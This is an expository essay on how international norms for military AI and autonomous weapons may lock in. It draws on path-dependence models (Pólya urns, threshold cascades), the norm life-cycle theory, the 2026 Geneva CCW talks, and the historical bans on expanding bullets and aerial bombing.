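# Timing and path dependence in how international norms for AI become fixed

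## What an international norm is and what it means for one to lock in

International norms for artificial intelligence (AI) are the expectations that governments share about how states ought to develop and use AI. Most of the diplomacy so far concerns war. Dozens of governments have endorsed declarations on military AI, and armed forces use AI in weapons and in choosing targets. Diplomats in Geneva have spent more than a decade discussing limits on weapons that attack without a human decision, but no treaty on such weapons exists yet.

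Early choices about a new technology sometimes outlast the circumstances in which people made them, and sometimes leave no trace. For AI, it is an open question which early moves governments will later find hard to undo: what they declare, what their armed forces do, or what they forbid.

### Norms, practice and law

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and political scientists broadly accept this definition. For states, this means a shared expectation about how they ought to behave. One example is the protection of army medics. After the Genevan banker Henry Dunant witnessed the battle of Solferino in 1859, he and his colleagues had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war. Today almost nobody disputes that medics should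 be protected.

The "ought" separates a norm from a habit, and it also means that a norm can exist while some states break it. In the 1990s the United States kept landmines in South Korea but repeatedly explained why it had to. Finnemore and Sikkink reason that without a norm against mines, it would have had nothing to explain. They therefore look for evidence of norms in governments' justifications, and treat actual behaviour as a separate matter.

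Only some norms are legally binding. *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (Sweijs and Romansky, 2024) uses "norm" only for expectations that are not. The broader sense, which includes law, makes it easier to follow one expectation from a speech to a declaration to a treaty.

State practice is what states do, as distinct from what they say or sign. One example is the Soviet Union sending a satellite over other countries in 1957 without asking them. International lawyers use the term more broadly. The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, also counts verbal acts as practice and ranks no form of practice above another. Its conclusions are annexed to the UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2019). The narrow sense is better here because whether words or deeds matter more is in dispute.

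Customary law is binding law that arises when states follow a practice and believe that it is legally required. The rule that armies must distinguish civilians from combatants is customary, so it binds even a state that never joined the treaties containing it. Timing matters under several of the International Law Commission's conclusions on custom. Custom can form quickly, because a practice needs no minimum duration if it is widespread, representative and consistent. Silence can count as acceptance if states were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. A state can exempt itself from a rule by objecting persistently, but only if it starts while the rule is still forming. A UN resolution cannot create custom by itself, but it can be evidence of custom or contribute to its development.

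A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it, such as the 1997 Ottawa treaty, whose members give up anti-personnel landmines. A political declaration is a text that governments endorse without taking on legal duties. The United States launched one in 2023, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Sweijs and Romansky note that critics fault it for not defining "responsible AI".

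Under a consensus rule, any member can block a decision by objecting. The main forum for AI weapons, the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), works this way, and its 128 parties add bans as separate protocols. In November 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported, or were open to, negotiating a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States and Russia opposed a treaty mandate, which was enough to stop it. Løvold (2026), whose organisation, Lex International, favours a treaty, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" by half past three on the final morning. A group of governmental experts (GGE) will now draft "an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and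 the parties will then decide whether it should be binding. The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed the outcome as a significant step forward, while campaigners saw it as the lowest common denominator, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

### Path dependence and lock-in

On more than half of the world's railway routes, the rails lie 4 feet 8½ inches (1.435 metres) apart, although engineers have mostly preferred wider gauges. As Puffert recounts in the encyclopedia article *Path Dependence*, the railway pioneer George Stephenson copied the width from the horse-drawn coal tramways he knew near Newcastle. It spread, and no company could easily switch alone, because new wheels had to fit old track and railway companies gained from running trains on their neighbours' lines.

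Path dependence is a process in which early events change which outcomes are likely or feasible later. It can produce lock-in, a condition in which leaving an established rule or practice requires greater sacrifices than most actors will accept.

Scholars disagree about how much the term "path dependence" should cover. Rixen and Viola, in *Uses and Abuses of the Concept of Path Dependence*, object that writers use it to mean a variety of things, and Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, observes that it now covers almost any process where someone can claim to find increasing returns. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, distinguishes a broad use from a narrow one. In the broad use, earlier events affect later ones in any way. In the narrow use, which he adopts, each step along a path makes the next step along it more likely because switching to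 another path keeps getting harder. Mathematical models of such processes show why the early steps matter most.

Because "lock-in" already names the narrow idea, there is good reason to use "path dependence" broadly. Pierson himself points out that a path may matter because it provokes a reaction in another direction. For example, when CCW talks in 1996 produced only partial limits on landmines, the governments that wanted a ban wrote one outside the convention. Løvold expects something similar now, concluding that states serious about regulating AI weapons will have to pursue rules elsewhere.

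A rule's age is poor evidence of lock-in. Suppose two states agree not to build a weapon that neither finds useful, and fifty years later neither has built it. The agreement may have had no effect, since both states might make the same choice without it as long as their interests haven't changed. Now suppose the weapon becomes cheap and effective, but both states still abstain because breaking the agreement would alienate allies, prompt the rival to build the weapon too, and require a public withdrawal from a treaty. Those consequences are now holding the rule in place. The two cases look identical until interests shift, so the best evidence of lock-in comes from times when a powerful state would like to be rid of the norm.

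The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, whose critique Puffert summarises, argue that an arrangement that looks inferior may be the best one available once the cost of changing it is counted. That is a fair point about efficiency, but it doesn't refute the historical claim, since early events may still be the reason that change is so expensive. Puffert adds that people often commit before they can know which option will work out well. Governments deciding on AI weapons are in roughly that position.

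The other, harder complication is that norms can change what states want. Finnemore and Sikkink describe a final stage in which people take a norm for granted and stop debating it, and they note that campaigners often redefine interests. If a state seems to have "no interest" in a forbidden weapon, that may be an effect of the prohibition.

Permissive practices can also lock in. An army that has bought thousands of autonomous drones, written its manuals around them and cut the number of operators would find it expensive to comply with a later ban.

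### Statements, practice or prohibitions

Constructivist scholars, who hold that shared ideas shape what states want, put great weight on early statements, as do many diplomats. Finnemore and Sikkink give the best-known account of how norms spread and become established. First, people they call norm entrepreneurs persuade an initial group of states. Once enough states have joined, others quickly follow because they want to conform and be seen as legitimate, a stage called a norm cascade. The tipping point rarely comes before a third of all states have adopted the norm. Finally, states come to take the norm for granted. Women's suffrage followed this course. About 20 states adopted it in the eighty-odd years up to 1930, and about 48 more did so in the next 20 years. For landmines, 60 states supported a ban by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December.

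If norms spread this way, early wording matters a great deal, because latecomers join a text that others have framed. But Finnemore and Sikkink concede that nobody has explained why tipping happens or how to predict it. The number of supporting states can also be misleading. Stop Killer Robots listed 98 states in Geneva as backing a negotiation, far more than a third of either the CCW's 128 parties or the UN's 193 members, and no cascade has followed. Backing a negotiation is less than adopting a rule, and the opponents included what Finnemore and Sikkink call critical states, those without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose. Governments may also endorse a norm for the sake of their reputation and change nothing they do, which Sweijs and Romansky call "norm signalling".

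Scholars of military practice start with what soldiers and engineers do. When an army fields a system, trains its operators and writes its procedures, it settles what counts as normal use in far more detail than any declaration does, often with no public debate. Realists, who explain international politics by power and security interests, also give more weight to what states do than to what they say, but they think the interests of strong states drive both conduct and rules. On this view, early practice predicts the eventual norm without causing it. If realists are right, a practice will last only as long as the interests behind it, and nothing has locked in. The book *Norms, Practices, and Social Change in Global Politics* combines the norm-centred and practice-centred approaches to explain both change and continuity.

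Customary law partly supports the practice view, since conduct on the battlefield counts towards custom and silence about that conduct may count as consent. But the Commission also separates law from "mere usage or habit", and widespread use of a weapon can turn opinion against it, as happened with landmines.

Humanitarian campaigners argue for prohibiting weapons early. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) carried a warning, days before the November conference, that inaction would leave civilians dangerously exposed. During the conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to act now to preserve "meaningful human control", the phrase that campaigners and many states use for the human role that must remain in the use of force. Campaigners reason that states give up least if they ban a weapon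 before their armies depend on it, and they can cite the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which came before any army had fielded them widely. However, the states most likely to want a weapon are the least likely to give it up in advance, and drafters must define something that hardly exists. It may already be getting late for such a ban on autonomous weapons, which the Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) described as arms that may become common on battlefields.

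The candidates overlap, since a ban begins as a statement and lawyers count statements as practice. But they suggest different things to watch while the experts draft their instrument in 2027 and 2028. Someone who gives most weight to statements will follow the definitions and verbs in the text, while someone who gives most weight to practice will follow what armies deploy in the meantime. A campaigner will worry that two more years of deployment will make any ban impractical.

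### The AI conduct at issue

Autonomous weapons have drawn the most diplomatic attention. An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that countries are already using such weapons and that 128 countries had agreed on a text defining the lethal ones. Governments still dispute whether the existing laws of war are enough to govern these weapons.

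AI is also used in decisions that a person formally makes. Targeting software can sift surveillance data and propose targets, which an officer then approves or rejects. A rule limited to autonomous weapons would not cover this software, however quickly the officer decides. In nuclear command, the concern is AI in the systems that detect an attack, advise leaders and transmit launch orders.

The most capable AI models present a different problem because companies build most of them. Under the Commission's conclusions, company conduct does not count as practice that creates customary law. Companies and technical bodies can still set standards, which Sweijs and Romansky call "small n" norms, and these may shape what governments come to expect. Governments have discussed the most capable models mainly at a series of AI summits that began in 2023.

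Sweijs and Romansky argue that norms spread more easily when states can agree to them, verify them and enforce them. Norms for AI are hard to verify. An inspector can count landmines, but can't tell by looking at a drone whether its software requires a human's approval.

### Main events, 1957 to November 2026

- October 1957: The Soviet Union launches Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite.
- December 1963: The UN General Assembly adopts a declaration of legal principles for outer space.
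- January 1967: States begin signing the Outer Space Treaty.
- October 1980: A UN conference in Geneva adopts the CCW.
- October 1995: CCW parties adopt a protocol banning blinding laser weapons.
- December 1997: More than 120 states sign the Ottawa treaty banning anti-personnel landmines.
- May 2014: CCW parties hold their first informal meeting on autonomous weapons.
- July 2015: The UN publishes an expert group's voluntary norms for state conduct in cyberspace.
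- December 2015: A cyberattack cuts off electricity in parts of Ukraine.
- November 2017: The CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons meets for the first time.
- 2019: The same group agrees on eleven guiding principles.
- February 2023: The Netherlands hosts the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), and the United States launches its Political Declaration.
- November 2023: The United Kingdom hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
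- September 2024: South Korea hosts the second REAIM summit.
- November 2024: The American and Chinese presidents affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- February 2025: The United States and the United Kingdom decline to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit.
- February 2026: The United States and China decline to endorse the declaration of the third REAIM summit, in Spain; India hosts the fourth AI summit.
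- September 2026: The CCW's expert group agrees on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons.
- November 2026: CCW parties fail to agree on treaty negotiations and tell the group to draft an instrument by 2028.

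## How early events become hard to reverse: the models and their tests

Social scientists explain the lasting effect of early events with a few simple models from mathematics, economics and sociology. The models help to distinguish how much an early event shifts the likely outcome from how hard the shift is to undo later. Diplomatic histories often conflate the two.

### The Pólya urn

In the Pólya urn model, named after George Pólya, a very large urn starts with one red ball and one white ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds a new ball of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full.

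If the first draw is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one white, a red share of 2/3. The expected share stays at 2/3 from then on, because later draws don't change it on average. If R of the N balls are red, the next ball added is red with probability R/N, so the expected number of red balls is R + R/N out of N + 1, which is again a share of R/N. The first draw has therefore raised the expected final red share from 1/2 to 2/3, and red will end up with the majority three times out of four.

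Once the urn holds 50 red balls and 50 white, a red draw raises the red share to 51/101, about 50.5 per cent. This draw is as much a matter of luck as the first, but it moves the expected final share by only 1/202, compared with 1/6 for the first. At the start, every final share from 0 to 100 per cent was equally likely, but from 50–50 the final share will almost certainly lie between 35 and 65 per cent.

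Pierson points out that a hundred Pólya urns would probably settle at a hundred different shares. This gives a precise meaning to the claim that early events matter most. The urn is a weak model of lock-in, though. The leading colour's share has no tendency to grow, and later draws matter less only because the urn already holds more balls.

The economist W. Brian Arthur studied processes with increasing returns, in which the option that is ahead gains more than its present share. In a simple example, balls are added to an urn one at a time, and the chance that the next ball is red is x²/(x²+(1−x)²), where x is the present share of red balls. The chance is 1/2 when x is 1/2, 4/5 when x is 2/3, and almost 99 per cent when x is 9/10, so a colour that is ahead tends to get further ahead.

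*The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025) reviews the general mathematics. At each step, the expected change in the red share is the chance of adding red minus the present share, divided by the new number of balls. The share can settle only where that chance equals the share, which under the squared rule happens at 0, 1/2 and 1. The middle point is unstable because any small lead grows, so one colour takes over. Once the urn holds 100 red balls and one white, the chance that another white ball is ever added is about 1 per cent.

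Arthur modeled customers choosing between two products. Each newcomer asks an odd number of earlier customers, at least three, what they bought and then copies the majority. Franchini and Balzan (2022) note in *Large Deviations Theory of Increasing Returns* that one product almost surely reaches a monopoly as the number of customers grows without limit. Chance can determine which product wins. *Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure* (Ermoliev, Arthur and Kaniovski, 1987) describes a wide class of such systems, in which early random fluctuations select one of several possible structures.

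The two urns have different implications for timing. Under the squared rule, a red first draw gives red about an 88 per cent chance of taking over. With 50 balls of each colour, a red draw raises that chance from 50 to about 57 per cent, a far bigger effect than the same draw has in a Pólya urn. So where feedback is strong, a contest can stay open for a long time if the sides stay level, and a late push can still decide it. Once one side has a clear lead, the same push does almost nothing.

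Few real processes start with as little history as an urn holding two balls. Franchini shows that an urn that starts almost empty can develop in many ways, while one that starts with a substantial stock follows a nearly predictable path. Norms seem to work similarly, since Finnemore and Sikkink stress that a new norm always has to compete with older ones. For autonomous weapons, the starting stock included the laws of war and decades of experience with mines and homing missiles, all of which existed before anyone proposed a treaty.

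The urn model also differs from politics because balls are never removed from the urn, while governments do withdraw from treaties and scrap weapons. Cantner (2016) finds that convergence on one outcome can be reversed under certain conditions, and suggests that differences among users may matter. The mathematics cannot determine what a ball represents in diplomacy, or whether a signature should count as much as an order for ten thousand drones.

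### Why commitments build up in politics

Arthur traced increasing returns in technology to four sources: set-up costs, learning, coordination and expectations that adapt to what others seem likely to do. The economic historian Douglass North argued that institutions have all four, and Pierson extended the argument to politics. Each source has counterparts in diplomacy.

Set-up costs are what people must spend before an arrangement is useful. The members of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention created an organisation in The Hague with inspectors and approved laboratories, and each member had to set up a national office to deal with it. Governments that wanted a different arrangement would have to pay for most of this again, so repairing the old one is usually cheaper.

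Rules become easier to use as people learn them. Finnemore and Sikkink recount that after the first Geneva Convention, the Red Cross helped states teach the new rules to their soldiers. An officer trained on one set of rules applies it faster and with fewer mistakes, and switching to a new set would waste some of that training.

Coordination effects arise when a choice becomes more valuable as others make it too. Diplomatic immunity is a clear example. A government that protects foreign envoys gains most when nearly every other government protects envoys on the same terms, because its own diplomats then know what protection to expect in any capital. A government that devised its own rules would gain little from doing so.

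With adaptive expectations, governments act on what they expect others to do, and their actions help make those expectations come true. A government that expects its neighbours to stay without nuclear weapons has less reason to build them, and its restraint reassures the neighbours. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 works partly by making these expectations more stable. If several governments came to expect the treaty to collapse, they would have more reason to build weapons, which would speed the collapse.

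Pierson identifies authority as a source of path dependence that Arthur and North leave out. Those who hold power can rewrite the rules to keep it. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a decision, and because amendments to the UN Charter need ratification by all five permanent members, each can also block an attempt to remove the veto.

He also argues that politics corrects its mistakes less well than markets do. A firm with a bad product loses customers, but a poor institution rarely faces a rival that takes its members away. Politicians also care most about the near future. In 1981 David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, declined to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010. Leaving an established path creates difficulties now, while the benefits usually go to a successor. Designers also often make institutions hard to change on purpose,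 for instance by requiring unanimity, to bind their opponents or themselves.

This last point also applies to arms control, but the effect depends on what exists when the members adopt the unanimity rule. The rule protects a ban if one is already in force, and otherwise protects the freedom to build weapons.

The argument about weak competition carries over less well. Pierson himself says that models of competition may be helpful in international relations. If one army gains a large advantage by breaking a rule, its rivals have a strong reason to do the same. Military rivalry can therefore undo a prohibition that puts armies at a disadvantage, and this has few parallels in areas such as pension policy. Rivalry can also lock in a practice, because no army wants to be the first to give up a useful weapon.

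Governments can sometimes end a locked-in arrangement by ordering everyone to switch at once, as the British government did with the metric system. Pierson regards that as an easy case because switching costs were low and the main problem was getting everyone to move together. States have no government above them to give such an order, so a treaty conference is the nearest equivalent.

### Thresholds and cascades

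In an urn model, chance decides each step, but governments watch one another and choose. In a second family of models, each actor's choice depends on how many others have already acted.

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people milling around a square where a riot might start. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and soon all 100 are rioting.

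If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, and the riot ends with one participant. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a demented troublemaker, although the two crowds differ only in one person's threshold.

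In general, the share of people who have joined at each step equals the share whose thresholds are at or below the previous step's share. The process stops when the share no longer changes, much as the share of one color in an urn settles only where it equals the chance that the next ball added is that color.

In diplomacy, a government's threshold is the number of other states that must commit before it will. A treaty may stall because most governments reject it, or because most would sign only after ten others had and only three are ready to begin. The list of signatures would be the same in both cases, which is why Granovetter warned against inferring individual dispositions from collective outcomes. The warning also applies to popular treaties, since some governments join only because others did.

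Granovetter assumed that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let simulated people sometimes join too early or hold back too long. In groups of 100 with an average threshold of 25, only a quarter of the cascades reached nearly everyone when people followed their thresholds exactly, and the rest failed. With a little randomness in each decision, the groups converged on full participation, because chance moves filled the gaps at which cascades had stalled. In groups of 10, the randomness helped far less, and outcomes remained almost as hard to predict as before.

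A plausible diplomatic equivalent of such randomness is an election that brings in a government keen on disarmament. The UN's 193 members are closer in number to the larger groups, so a norm that needs only broad support may survive a few reluctant governments. But few states can build the most advanced weapons, and one of them deciding to go first or hold out could determine whether a norm takes hold among them.

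### The norm life cycle

Finnemore and Sikkink's account of how norms develop is a verbal threshold model in which motives differ at each stage. To persuade the first states, norm entrepreneurs need an organisation to work from, and often new language that makes an accepted practice look wrong. They may also have to break existing standards of good behaviour, as the suffragettes did by smashing the windows of government buildings.

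If a cascade follows, governments join even without pressure at home. Finnemore and Sikkink attribute this to conformity, the wish for legitimacy, and leaders' desire to think well of themselves. In the last stage, called internalisation, professions and habit keep the norm in place. Military lawyers, for example, learn the rule as part of the job. The sequence can stop at any point. Many of the people who campaigned against slavery and for women's suffrage also campaigned against alcohol, but that campaign never reached the tipping point.

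The best evidence that countries' motives for adopting a norm change over time comes from women's suffrage. Before 1930 no country had given women the vote without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, but after 1930 countries did so without such pressure. This is more informative than a rising number of adopters, which could just mean that many countries were changing for their own reasons at about the same time.

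The evidence for a threshold of one third of states is much weaker. Finnemore and Sikkink call the claim tentative, and in both of their cases, suffrage and landmines, scholars located the tipping point after the cascade had happened. One third is also only a minimum, so passing it does not guarantee a cascade. Their related claim, that "critical states" matter more than others, can be used to make forecasts if analysts name those states beforehand, for example by listing the producers and users of a weapon. But Finnemore and Sikkink also count states with special moral stature, such as South Africa in the landmine campaign, which are hard to identify in advance. A norm can also spread without every critical state, as the landmine ban did without the United States.

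Later scholars have criticised the life cycle model for assuming that norms develop in only one direction. Norms can decay after governments appear to have internalised them. The prohibition of torture seemed beyond debate until the United States authorised waterboarding after the attacks of September 2001. Critics also object that the model treats a norm as having a fixed meaning that states either accept or reject, when governments keep arguing about that meaning as they adopt the norm. For example, two governments can both endorse "human control" over weapons and mean different things by it.

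### Tipping points in the laboratory

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) varied the number of supporters in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, whereas historical cases can't show what would have happened with fewer. They recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, participants met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it at the same time. Both earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Participants saw only their own and their partner's choices, yet every group soon settled on a single name.

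The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. In the five groups where confederates made up less than a quarter of members, an average of only 6 per cent of the others were using the new name by the last round. In the five groups where they made up a quarter or more, the majority adopted it. Where confederates made up 25 to 27 per cent of a group, between 72 and 100 per cent of the others switched. Two of the groups differed by a single confederate, and the majority adopted the new name only in the group with the extra one.

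The largest committed minority that failed to overturn its group's convention was 21 per cent of the group, and the smallest that succeeded was 25 per cent. At least in this setting, that rules out an earlier theoretical claim that a committed tenth is enough. The result also fits a simple model in which people pick whichever name has worked best in the encounters they remember. In the model, longer memories raise the tipping point and so make a convention harder to overturn, but a minority well below half the group can still overturn it even when people remember more than a hundred encounters.

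Centola and colleagues warn that 25 per cent is not a universal figure and that real people have emotional ties to established behaviour. Relations between states differ from the experiment in bigger ways. The participants had no reason to prefer one name to another, whereas a state that gives up a weapon may lose something it values. The players also had equal influence, unlike states. The 25 per cent figure also doesn't confirm Finnemore and Sikkink's third, because it is the size of the unyielding minority needed to overturn a convention, while the third is the share of states that have usually adopted a new norm before others rush to follow. The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that a committed minority can replace a rule that lasts only because everyone gains from doing the same thing.

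### Telling lock-in from lasting interests

All these models start from choices that could have gone either way. A realist can reply that choices about war are rarely this open, because the interests of strong states settle them. On this view, the early declaration that seems to have caused the later treaty was itself a result of those interests, and a treaty would have followed without it.

The objection is a serious one, because most histories of successful norms begin with the success and work backwards, and somebody can always find an early statement that resembles the final rule. Pierson makes the opposite complaint about explanations that start from usefulness. An institution may serve a purpose today although it began by accident, or although the conditions that once favoured it have gone. He concludes that one has to go back and look. Three questions make that search more definite:

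1. Was more than one outcome open at the start? Good evidence includes rival proposals with serious backing and officials who could not tell which would win. If every powerful state already wanted the same rule, the early events probably decided little.
2. Can a feedback be identified? It should be possible to name the mechanism, such as training that a change would waste, and to show that it raised the cost of leaving over time. Records in which officials cite that cost as a reason to stay are especially valuable.
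3. Did the rule survive a change in the interests of powerful states? A new technology, a war or a change of government may make a state want to be free of a rule. If the state stays anyway, or leaves and pays heavily for it, its original interests cannot explain why the rule lasted.

The Security Council veto shows that feedback can preserve an arrangement even when there was little doubt that it would be adopted. At San Francisco in 1945, smaller states, with Australia prominent among them, tried to limit the veto, but the great powers would not accept a Charter without it. The feedback comes from the five permanent members' power to block any amendment that would weaken them. The veto has survived a large shift in power, and Germany, Japan and India have sought permanent seats for decades without success. Realists are right that the interests of 1945 explain the veto's origin, but it has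 outlasted the distribution of power that produced it because of this feedback.

The question about changed interests cannot yet be answered for many rules, because no powerful state has wanted to break them. This will often be true of norms for AI, most of which are only a few years old. Governments can also endorse a rule in speeches while their armed forces ignore it, so the question has to cover conduct as well as words. A rule is stronger when a government makes excuses for breaking it than when a government breaks it openly and others say nothing.

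## When rules can be made: before use, at first use or after

Governments can shape a norm by acting early, but this is hard with a new technology because people know least about what a rule should cover when it would be least burdensome to adopt.

The British scholar David Collingridge described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and writers on technology policy now call it the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, a government could easily change its course, but it knows too little about the likely harm to justify doing so. By the time the harm is obvious, people depend on the technology and "control has become costly and slow". In 1900, for example, a city could have planned its growth around trams instead of cars, but few people foresaw smog or mass road deaths. By 1960 both were well known, but millions of people lived in suburbs that they could reach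 only by car.

Regulating a weapon early, or ex ante, means making rules before armies have used it, or used it widely, in battle. An Oxford University seminar on the research of Neil Renic, who studies the regulation of war, distinguished this from making rules once armies have begun to use the weapon but not widely, and from making them after armies have used it widely for a sustained period.

### Why early agreements are weak and late ones change little

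Collingridge focused mainly on decisions inside one country. Rabitz (2025), in *A theory of international technology regulation*, asks what happens when the regulators are states with competing interests.

Two obstacles to agreeing on rules are greatest when a technology is new. The first is uncertainty about the science, the engineering and the commercial prospects. A government that can't tell whether a technology will prove profitable, dangerous or useless can't tell whether a proposed agreement is a good deal. The second is unequal capacity. A few countries usually own most of a new technology, so they expect most of the benefits and want light rules, while the rest expect mainly the risks and want strict ones. For example, governments with strong agricultural biotechnology industries favour rules that ease exports of genetically modified food, while governments without them favour precaution.

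While much about a technology is uncertain and few countries have it, states can agree on little more than declarations, recommendations and technical guidelines. Binding agreements become feasible as research reduces the uncertainty and the technology spreads. Meanwhile, companies, regulators, universities and armed forces organise themselves around the technology as it is. A rule that required something different would force all of them to reorganise, so late agreements tend to change little.

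Rabitz adds that the early guidelines contribute to lock-in, because governments that later want binding law build on the texts they already have. He therefore expects rules to become more binding over time while their content stays much the same, which can leave states with worse rules than they could have had. If he is right, a phrase that governments accept in a declaration because it isn't binding may end up in a treaty.

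His example of a mature technology is nuclear power. A handful of countries had reactors in the 1950s, and 32 had them by 2024. Some early agreements, such as those on liability for accidents, were binding, but many safety rules were non-binding standards, including those the International Atomic Energy Agency issued in 1978. Within a year of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments adopted two conventions, one on notifying other countries of an accident and one on providing help. Both dealt with the aftermath of accidents rather than their prevention, and gave legal force to existing non-binding arrangements. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety likewise turned technical provisions into binding standards, but its reporting and review requirements were weak, and it created no firm duty to shut down unsafe reactors. Disputes about transparency continued through the Fukushima accident in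 2011.

Synthetic biology, the design or re-engineering of living things, is still at the early stage. The World Health Organization has issued non-binding guidelines on genetically modified mosquitoes. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have discussed misuse without agreeing on specific rules, and decisions under the Convention on Biological Diversity mostly restate existing commitments. Specialists still disagree about how to distinguish synthetic biology from older genetic engineering. A few industrialised countries and China do most of the research. The United States has resisted rules that would burden its companies or weaken their intellectual property, while countries with little research of their own want access to the technology or protection from it.

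The nuclear case is good evidence about the content of the rules, since the treaties can be compared with the earlier guidelines, but it is weaker evidence about what caused them. Rabitz infers lock-in partly from the fact that even Chernobyl did not lead to strong international oversight. Governments, however, may never have wanted foreign inspectors to have power over their reactors, which would explain the weak oversight without lock-in. Synthetic biology can't test the later part of the theory, because Rabitz finds no lock-in there yet. The two cases do support the claim that negotiators tend to work from the texts they inherit, even weak ones.

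Rabitz expects the early obstacles to be severe for AI and autonomous weapons, because the risks are uncertain and a few countries do most of the research. He doesn't think failure is certain, because governments can sometimes overcome their differences by trading concessions on unrelated subjects.

### Military usefulness and moral shock

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, compared attempts to restrict weapons, from ancient bans on poison to the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. They conclude that governments deciding whether to restrict a weapon weigh its military value, which usually matters most, against how horrible it seems. Whether a ban holds depends on practical matters such as how clear the rule is, whether rivals can see each other complying, and how many states have to take part.

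Timing affects both the military and the moral arguments over banning a weapon. Before a weapon exists, no army depends on it, so it is easier to give up, but generals may refuse to renounce something that might prove decisive. There are also no victims yet to show the harm it does. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, delegates discussed a ban on gas shells that nobody had developed, and the American delegate Alfred Thayer Mahan objected that nobody could yet show they were inhumane.

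Campaigners often solve this problem by linking the new weapon to one that people already abhor, as opponents of blinding lasers did with the poison gas of the First World War. The political scientist Richard Price calls this "grafting". It works better when there are more bans to graft onto, which is one way early rules help later ones. Scharre and Lamberth also find that bans tend to build on earlier bans, sometimes with odd results. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention allows police to use tear gas on a crowd but forbids armies to use it on enemy soldiers.

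An early rule can therefore matter even when it fails to control the weapon it was written for, if it gives later negotiators wording, a precedent or a comparison to use. The histories of bullets and bombing are good tests of this idea because the bullet ban took hold quickly and the bombing ban broke down.

### Explosive and expanding bullets

In 1863 the Russian army developed a bullet for blowing up ammunition wagons, which exploded on hitting a hard surface. A version from 1867 also exploded in soft targets, including people. The Russian government offered to give up the bullet if other states did the same, perhaps to keep rivals from adopting it, and invited those states to a conference in St Petersburg in 1868.

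The resulting declaration banned explosive or inflammable projectiles weighing less than 400 grams, about the weight of a 30-millimetre shell. Its preamble set out the broader principle that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, so weapons that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men" go too far. But the ban applied only to wars that the parties fought "among themselves" (Finabel, 2026). Britain had pushed for this limit because it relied on technology to make up for its small army, including in colonial wars.

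In the 1890s British officers complained that the small bullets of their new rifles often failed to stop an attacker. The arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, began making a bullet that expanded inside the body. Finabel points out that the soft lead bullets of earlier decades had also tended to expand on impact, but critics could measure the new bullet against the 1868 declaration. When members of Parliament raised the matter in 1898, the government could answer that the bullet didn't explode, but it had more trouble answering the charge that the bullet violated the spirit of the declaration.

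At The Hague the next year, the British delegate, Sir John Ardagh, defended the bullet with an openly racist argument. He claimed that wounded Europeans would stop fighting but "savages" would keep charging. Other governments eagerly supported a ban, partly because they expected it to handicap only Britain. When Britain objected to the proposed wording, the president of the responsible commission replied that it resembled the language Britain had accepted in 1868. The conference adopted the ban without Britain, which joined in 1907. Some officers still wanted the bullet, but the government had come to worry more about its reputation.

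This is a fairly good case of path dependence, judged by the three questions for recognising it. The outcome was open, since Britain already had the bullet in service and a military argument for keeping it. There was feedback, because the 1868 text made the new bullet harder to defend. A powerful state also gave up a weapon that parts of its army wanted. But the sacrifice was small, because in 1910 the British army adopted a pointed bullet that tended to tumble inside the body and caused severe wounds without expanding.

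The principle behind the 1868 declaration has lasted better than its technical details. Armies now routinely use tracer rounds and small explosive rounds against equipment, many of them under 400 grams, which breaks the letter of the declaration, but they have not commonly used bullets meant to explode inside a person. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that rules made in advance do better when they address what a weapon is intended to do, since technical details are likely to change.

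### Bombing from the air

The 1899 conference also banned dropping projectiles from balloons, but only for five years. Delegates objected to bombs that nobody could aim and expected steerable airships to be more accurate before long.

By the 1907 Hague conference, governments had changed their minds about who would gain. France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aeronautics and opposed extending the ban. Britain, which had refused to ratify it in 1899, now supported it for fear that aircraft would threaten its naval supremacy. The conference renewed the ban, but most major powers never ratified the renewal. It also made clear that an existing rule against attacking undefended towns applied to bombardment "by whatever means", which included aircraft.

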